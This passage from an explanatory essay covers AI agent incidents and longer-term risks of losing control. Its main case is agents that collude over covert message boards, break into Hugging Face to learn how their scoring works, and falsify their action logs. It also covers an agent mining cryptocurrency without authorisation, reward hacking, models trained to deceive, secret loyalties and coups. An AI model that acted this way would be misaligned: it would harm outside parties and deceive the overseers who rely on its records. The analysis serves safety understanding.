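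The headline's phrase "freed itself" suggests that the agent left the company's servers, but the researchers describe an agent that used those servers for something unauthorised. They don't report how much computing power it used, whether it earned any coins or who would have received them. They also don't quote any of its reasoning, so readers can't tell whether it was trying to get money for a later purpose.

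It isn't clear which model did the mining. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but reports it in a section about collecting training data, for which the team used several models. Axios names ROME as the agent, which may be right. The researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect", which sounds like instrumental convergence but could just mean a by-product of letting the agent use tools.

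Despite these gaps, the case shows that an agent can divert computing power without anyone telling it to, and that its developers may at first mistake this for an attack by a human. The case is only weak evidence about why an agent would do this.

### The Hugging Face break-in

There is much more evidence about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had described in 2023 how AI systems might siphon off resources and cover their tracks. The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

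OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said was not intended for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

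#### Why the agents did it

The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

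| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

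Scoring was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so only the large differences mean much. None of the listed motives is a wish for power over people, and the agents had the narrow goal of getting a passing score.

Even so, 66 of the agents were interested in gaining infrastructure or login details. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. This fits the prediction that agents will seek resources that help with many goals. It also weakens the reassuring claim that agents with short-term goals have little reason to gather resources, since a few days were enough when the agents had large computing budgets and no legitimate way to succeed.

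In terms of Carlsmith's incentive conditions, an impossible task makes the best permitted option nearly worthless. If an agent values success at 100 and both failure and the permitted option at 0, and the attempt itself subtracts 5, then breaking the rules has a higher expected value than the permitted option whenever the chance of success is above 5%. The agents had also misjudged how they would be scored. OpenAI's scoring program didn't read their records, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

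The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued but avoided actions that might have disrupted Hugging Face's servers. Such concerns seldom changed what the agents did, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

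#### How they worked together

The agents divided up work, asked for help and developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans, though some of their efforts ended in conflict. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator.

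Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of a passing score because the results would help other agents. A few needed persuading. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, and pressed them to volunteer.

The agents in this case mostly wanted information, which they could copy without leaving any agent with less. A general way of fooling the scoring program, for example, would have been as useful to the thousandth agent as to the first. Money or land would be harder to share, and one reason to doubt that agents would seek power together is that they would have to divide what they gained. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and the investigators couldn't examine how much that mattered.

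#### What the people in charge could see

OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the agents stopped on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI couldn't use whatever control it had over the agents until it noticed the attack.

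OpenAI had some warning. In June, agents had gained unauthorised control of an internal system and used it to leave one another messages. OpenAI investigated after an outage on July 4 and switched to a clean copy of the system. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day of the experiments restarting, so the behaviour is unlikely to have come from one unusual agent.

Agents also tampered with the records of their actions. At least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The trials seem to have been small, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But the false entries could also have misled anyone using the same records to supervise the agents. This is a problem for proposals to let agents act first and have people check a ledger afterwards.

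The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, kept to seven agreed questions and had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that OpenAI had too much influence for the work to count as independent.

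The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages come from records the team could partly check, so they are more reliable than the account of motives.

### When OpenAI held back

Developers can respond to findings like these by slowing down. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training on August 18 and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures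 were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model met the threshold and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

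OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that competition doesn't always force a developer to sell a model that fails its tests. OpenAI had announced no legal order to withhold it, and its rivals were ready to take its customers. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it may have lost relatively little by withholding the model. A company with no other product might decide differently.

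Cancelling a model's release also protects only the public. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never intended to sell. To prevent such an attack, a developer has to restrict what its agents can access during training and testing.

### Staged tests and real behaviour

Critics can fairly object that many of these tests almost invite bad behaviour, in situations that an agent sorting invoices would seldom face. In the blackmail scenario, the agent faced a threat, knew a secret and had few other options. Agents in ExploitGym were told to hack, and some LessWrong commenters want developers to stop using it because so many of its tasks are impossible.

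But ordinary work also contains impossible tasks. An accountant may ask an agent to reconcile two sets of figures that can't both be right, and an agent that has learned to get a good result by any means might alter one of them. An agent that gets a high score without doing what its developers intended is reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls "a common problem in training and evaluations". The report also warns that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. The staged tests are therefore better evidence of which circumstances are dangerous than of how often those circumstances occur.

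Another possible explanation is that the models are role-playing. Their training text includes stories about rogue AI and ruthless tycoons, so a scene with a scheming executive may prompt them to continue the story. Role-play could explain much of the behaviour in the email and vending tests. That behaviour would then be less likely in less dramatic settings, but it could still do harm. Whatever prompted them, the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached real servers and private data.

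Researchers also can't assume that a model that suspects it is being tested will always behave better than it would in real use, or always worse. Opus 4 blackmailed less when it said it was in a test. The ExploitGym agents knew they were being scored, and for many of them this was the reason for the attack.

### How often it happens

It is reassuring that known incidents are few compared with how often people use agents. In August, for example, Anthropic's monitor blocked a tiny share of the actions of the company's own agents. Some of the blocked actions were not attempts to seize resources, and the monitor may have missed some attempts.

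Tests that find no failures can't rule out rare ones. Even after 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

An average rate can also hide how failures cluster. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents on ExploitGym, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. But over 90% of the agents that had found the message board and were active during the attack took part in it. A firm that assumed each agent independently had a 2% chance of attacking would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds acting together.

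No good public data series shows whether incidents are becoming more common. METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But companies run more agents every month and choose which incidents to disclose, so the number of reported incidents could rise even if the rate per agent fell. For instance, OpenAI had found agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the public learned of it only in August.

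One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last that people will get. Calling it a major warning shot seems well supported, since hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack without their developer knowing, but the claim that it may be the last is a guess about future agents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. Companies would also have to publish how many agents they ran and what those agents could access before anyone could use such a log to calculate a rate of incidents.

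## When agents that follow instructions still serve bad ends

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing something OpenAI didn't want. Incidents like that would stop if every agent did exactly what its principal asked. But a principal can ask for something terrible, and competition between firms or governments can still lead to a result that none of them wanted, even if their agents are perfectly obedient.

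### Orders that people can refuse

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks in the streets, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators need soldiers to shoot, officials to process arrests and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need to persuade many people to help seize power, because agents could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers. A head of state could fill the armed forces and the civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law. Insiders at an AI company could train systems with a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve every customer but would side with the insiders when it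 mattered. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later systems they help build. A few people could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Rulers also have to worry about the population their soldiers come from. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if a government harms those people too much, its security forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. An automated force has no family among the people being harmed, so the government would have less to fear from harming them. AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

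Agents could refuse orders too. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups, independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. Agents might be a stronger barrier than people in one respect. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so plotters couldn't replace a copy that refused with one that would obey, as they could with military officers. But anyone able to retrain the model could change every copy at once.

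Governments may not want agents that can refuse orders. The US armed forces now insist on being allowed to put the AI they buy to "any lawful use". That excludes a coup, but in a crisis the people giving the orders may also decide what is lawful. An agent would then have to judge for itself whether an order is lawful, and it might wrongly refuse a legitimate government. Developers could limit the damage from such mistakes by letting agents decline an order but never act against the person who gave it.

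Coup plotters would have to trust their agents with a great deal of power and would have few people left to check on them. If the agents were misaligned, the coup could put the agents in charge instead of the plotters.

### Cheating through a machine

Most bad orders are much less serious than a coup. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how readily people give such orders and how readily AI carries them out. The experiments tested more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

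In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
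| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because the principal never has to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly deny that they are cheating, but turning a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. Changing the dial's labels didn't change the result.

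In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents. Another 975 people were paid to act as the human agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. About a quarter of the instructions included some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that when instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. GPT-4 would therefore carry out more of this cheating than human agents even if both received the same number of such requests.

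The pattern held in a tax game, in which participants had to declare their earnings and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of the fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. In this game, principals did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did less to prevent cheating than a ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's instructions. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that ban, so the company running the agent would have to write one for every kind of task.

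These experiments involved only a few cents, and developers train models much harder to refuse serious crimes than to refuse small lies about dice rolls. The results are therefore better evidence about everyday dishonesty, such as padded invoices and misleading advertisements, than about coups. The experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may refuse more or less often. Most participants, 74%, said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

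Requiring many people to comply can protect against a crime. If a crime needs ten people, each with an independent 42% chance of complying, it succeeds about once in 6,000 attempts. With ten agents that each have an independent 93% chance of complying, it succeeds about 48% of the time, and if the ten are copies that always decide alike, it succeeds 93% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so a chain of people provides less protection than this calculation suggests, but removing the people would still remove most of the chances for someone to refuse.

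### Harm that nobody orders

Nobody has to give a bad order for people to lose control gradually. Kulveit and colleagues make the argument in six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
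3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

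The argument depends mostly on the third claim. A shopper can get a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the shopper earns wages too. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for more than a century. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere unless someone redistributed it, and businesses would have less reason to produce coffee.

For evidence about states, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Its case suggests that strong institutions can survive one large source of easy money, but not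 that they could survive if the state no longer needed its people for anything.

In culture, harm has been limited because ideas need people to spread them. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out with those communities. If AI systems wrote, shared and responded to most cultural material, a destructive idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can just move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for tax revenue. The government could then try to silence critics by threatening to stop their payments.

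### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but decide less and less, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer meet their needs or protect their freedom.

| | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | People are rich, but direct a shrinking share of activity | AI outbids people for land, energy and materials |
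| Culture | Human art thrives at the margins, as Indigenous art does in North America today | AI-made culture becomes incomprehensible to people, or manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but AI writes and interprets the laws | The state treats people's involvement as a source of error or a security risk |

A relative loss can become an absolute one even while incomes are rising. Suppose a household earns £30,000 and spends £9,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If its income doubles to £60,000 but competition from AI firms makes those necessities eight times as expensive, they will cost £72,000 and the household can no longer afford them. Entertainment and medical advice might be nearly free by then, but those savings wouldn't help the household much.

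Whether relative loss would itself be a bad end depends more on values. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends they choose. Someone who has a comfortable life and no wish to direct anything may not think they have lost anything. The stronger objection is that relative loss would leave people with little means of preventing absolute loss.

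### Firms that serve one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way that agents that follow instructions could still serve bad ends. In his story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions and soon use it to automate nearly all of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries like materials, construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another because they can make deals faster than any firm that has to wait for a human. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

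At first people are delighted, because goods are cheap and laid-off staff get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the automated companies are doing, and courts struggle to find a harm to punish when prices keep falling. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs. By the time everyone agrees that the companies aren't serving people's long-term interests, nobody can shut them down without cutting off supplies that people depend on. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

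Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers automate first in one and engineers in another, and banks either lose their role or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more pushes them all in the same direction. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing one company's AI might change the outcome just as little. If so, people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

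The story is an illustration, so it can't show that any of this is likely. Paul Christiano objected that the companies in it seem to be misaligned in the ordinary way. He asked why an AI that really served a company's shareholders would value production for its own sake, and why an AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board itself would have told the AI to stop checking in so often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that it would then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards would fail to agree to do so, and competition law might forbid such an agreement.

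He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because small errors can build up. If each of 100 successive decisions preserved 99% of what the board wanted, only about 37% would be left. Regular meetings would let the board correct the errors before they accumulated, so the drift depends on competition strong enough to make boards give up the meetings. Critch's reply makes the story more coherent, but a board that noticed its dividends disappearing would have a good reason to bring the meetings back.

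### What competition did to two models

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how competing for an audience affects AI models. Two fairly small language models wrote sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. Another model simulated readers who chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained the writing models on the readers' reactions.

| Task | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
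| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less honest despite instructions to be truthful, so this wasn't quite a case of obedient agents doing harm. Developers in such a race would get dishonest agents without asking for them, and might keep them because those agents sell more.

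The readers were simulated, and a large percentage increase can start from a low level. A model with no competitors might also learn to mislead if its developers trained it to please the same audience. But competition gives developers a reason to continue the training after someone notices the lies. A seller without rivals could more easily give up the extra 6.3% of sales and stay in business than a seller whose rivals had taken the gain.

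### Whether aligned AI would raise the alarm

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment would be an existential threat if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its user. He argues that people would ask their AI what was likely to happen under different arrangements, and if it said one would leave them powerless, they would choose another.

Greenblatt expects shareholders, board members and politicians to protect their own power, and thinks their selfishness would be enough to keep some people in control. He finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations deceived them. He worries instead that some people would use AI to take power from the rest. If agents are obedient, he thinks, some people are much more likely to seize power than everyone is to lose it.

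One reply was that asking for advice would be too slow for a firm whose rivals don't wait. Greenblatt answered that people could let an aligned AI make the decisions, since what matters is who gets to spend the profits.

Kulveit doubted that the advice would be so useful. He imagined an AI telling a worried citizen that they were indeed losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help, but that it couldn't assist with anything that might destabilise the state. It would then offer mental health advice. An adviser like this would be following instructions from an institution rather than from the person asking.

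Users may also not want to hear a warning. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, half-seriously suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't make them any wiser. For example, someone may want a secure old age but not want to think about politics. An AI that respects the second wish could let the first fail without disobeying. Developers could build AI that nudges people towards wiser choices, but it would then be steering users towards what its developers consider wise.

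The dispute is partly about whether keeping people in control reduces a group's resources once or slows their growth every year. Suppose two groups start with equal resources that grow by 10% a year, and one insists on keeping people in charge. If that reduces its resources by a tenth once, it will hold about 47% of the combined total from then on. If it lowers the group's growth to 9% a year, its share will fall to 39% after 50 years and 29% after 100. Greenblatt expects something like the one-time loss, but nobody in the exchange had measurements that could settle the question.

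He also argued that keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since food for all of humanity costs about 1% of the world's output and would cost a smaller share as output grew. A critic answered that people want more than food, and that today's living standards cost roughly all of today's output. Both can be right, because in an economy a hundred times as large, today's living standards would cost about 1% of output. The difficult period would come earlier, when people were already out of work and supporting them was still expensive.

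### Whether smarter advisers help people cooperate

Aligned AI might help people escape races like the one between the two firms, by proposing fair deals, spotting cheats and explaining what everyone stands to lose. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that this could work but said he was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

His example was an arms race in which each side has an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they can't take back, so that the other side has to give way. A country with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated treaty because it suspects a trick it can't find.

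He also compared people's future position to that of monkeys with human representatives. The monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city, where some humans faithfully argue for the monkeys' interests. This leaves those humans less time than others to make money, so they slowly lose influence. The city keeps taxing the forest or bidding for it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell. This differs from Greenblatt's picture mainly in assuming that loyalty to the monkeys keeps putting their representatives at a disadvantage.

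A treaty's chance of passing depends heavily on how many parties have to agree. Suppose that AI advisers propose a treaty to 20 governments, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting it. If all 20 must accept, the treaty has only a 12% chance of passing. Better advisers that raised each government's chance to 99% would raise the treaty's chance to 82%. But if only 15 governments had to accept, the treaty would have a 99% chance even with the weaker advisers. Smarter advisers would therefore help most if they could design agreements that still work when a few parties stay out. That may be possible for a ban that members can enforce through trade, but it is much harder for an arms race, where one determined country can keep everyone else racing.

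### Handing over to better decision-makers

Losing control would matter less if agents made better decisions than people. Politicians take bribes, officials make mistakes, and voters support policies that hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that a government run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Some people in these debates see nothing wrong with humans having less power, as long as the system replacing them is wiser and cares about everyone in it.

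People already hand over some decisions for this reason. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. But a parliament can still change the bank's instructions or replace its governor. The case for handing decisions to agents is strongest when people can check the results and take the decisions back. It is much weaker when nobody can reverse the transfer, since an agent that seems wiser today might have flaws that only show up later.

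Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the agents, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They consider it permanent disempowerment only when people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it.

### What corporations show

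Grace's comparison with corporations, whose narrow aims people mostly keep in check, also applies here. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that shareholders are generally happy with what companies do for them, even though few know what their companies are doing. If companies run by people can serve owners who don't understand them, companies run by AI might too.

Raising a company's share price doesn't necessarily benefit its shareholders. Suppose a factory pays each shareholder an extra £100 by polluting the air, and the pollution does £300 worth of damage to each shareholder's health. The share price goes up, but each shareholder is £200 worse off. An AI told to maximise the share price would pollute even if it understood its instructions correctly. People limit such harm today through laws, lawsuits and boycotts. They can also buy shares in other companies, but that doesn't reduce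 the pollution.

Companies can resist such limits for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Governments eventually restricted smoking, but they had help from doctors, insiders who leaked documents, and voters whose relatives had died. The companies also depended on people as workers and customers.

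Corporate history is weaker evidence about companies without human staff, because these companies would have no employees who could leak documents and would not be limited to plans that a person can think of.

### Whether people would push back

The fullest critique of gradual scenarios is *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička. He objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, such as companies replacing workers, growing richer, influencing the government and then replacing more workers. He also expects opposing feedback, such as political movements against AI, rules that differ between countries, and ordinary people's resentment at losing their choices.

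People also respond to what they expect, as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A widespread fear of disempowerment could similarly change the future long before AI could disempower anyone. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a *social singularity*. He also borrows a historian's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

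The objection is persuasive against any forecast in which people don't resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make organising harder. They don't estimate how strong the resistance or the companies' influence would be, and Jedlička gives no reason to think that resistance would usually succeed.

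When people push back probably matters more than how angry they are. A strike by lorry drivers can stop a country's deliveries only while lorries need drivers. Protests, taxes and elections work better while governments and companies still depend on the people who protest, pay and vote. If people push back early, gradual disempowerment may never get far. But pushing back early is harder, because the harm is less visible and the benefits of AI are arriving.

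Jedlička does not present conflict as reassuring either, suggesting that the most serious disruption may come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI. A frightened public might also support a leader who promises order, and that leader could use agents to stay in power.

### When the harm would last

Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides, the public rose up or a foreign power won a war. A ruler with loyal agents could have much less to fear from the army and the public, and the agents could go on enforcing the ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. For a seizure of power to last, the agents would have to do enough of the work of soldiers and officials that people could no longer stop the ruler by refusing to cooperate, and they would have to obey the ruler over the law. Rivals at home and abroad would also have to lack agents good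 enough to resist the ruler's. This last condition might be hard to meet while several countries and companies have AI of similar quality, and easier if one of them gained a long lead.

A gradual loss of control could begin with choices that are all reversible. Suppose a town lets an agent run its water supply. If the town keeps its engineers, it can take over again within a week. If it has dismissed them, it may need years to train replacements. If the company that owns the agent can shut off the water whenever the council threatens to stop using it, the town may never regain control. The agent could do the same work equally well in all three cases.

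One critic named three conditions that would make a lasting loss of this kind unlikely: AI systems that don't tell serious lies to their owners, no strong property rights for AI until people have good reason to trust it, and no war so threatening that governments would accept any risk to win it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly agreed that these conditions were likely to hold, but thought serious disempowerment could happen anyway. For example, agents might make most of the decisions in practice without ever getting legal rights.

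Kulveit and colleagues propose three measures to catch the process early. These are AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. None of them shows whether people could take the decisions back. A company could test this by switching off one department's agents for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.
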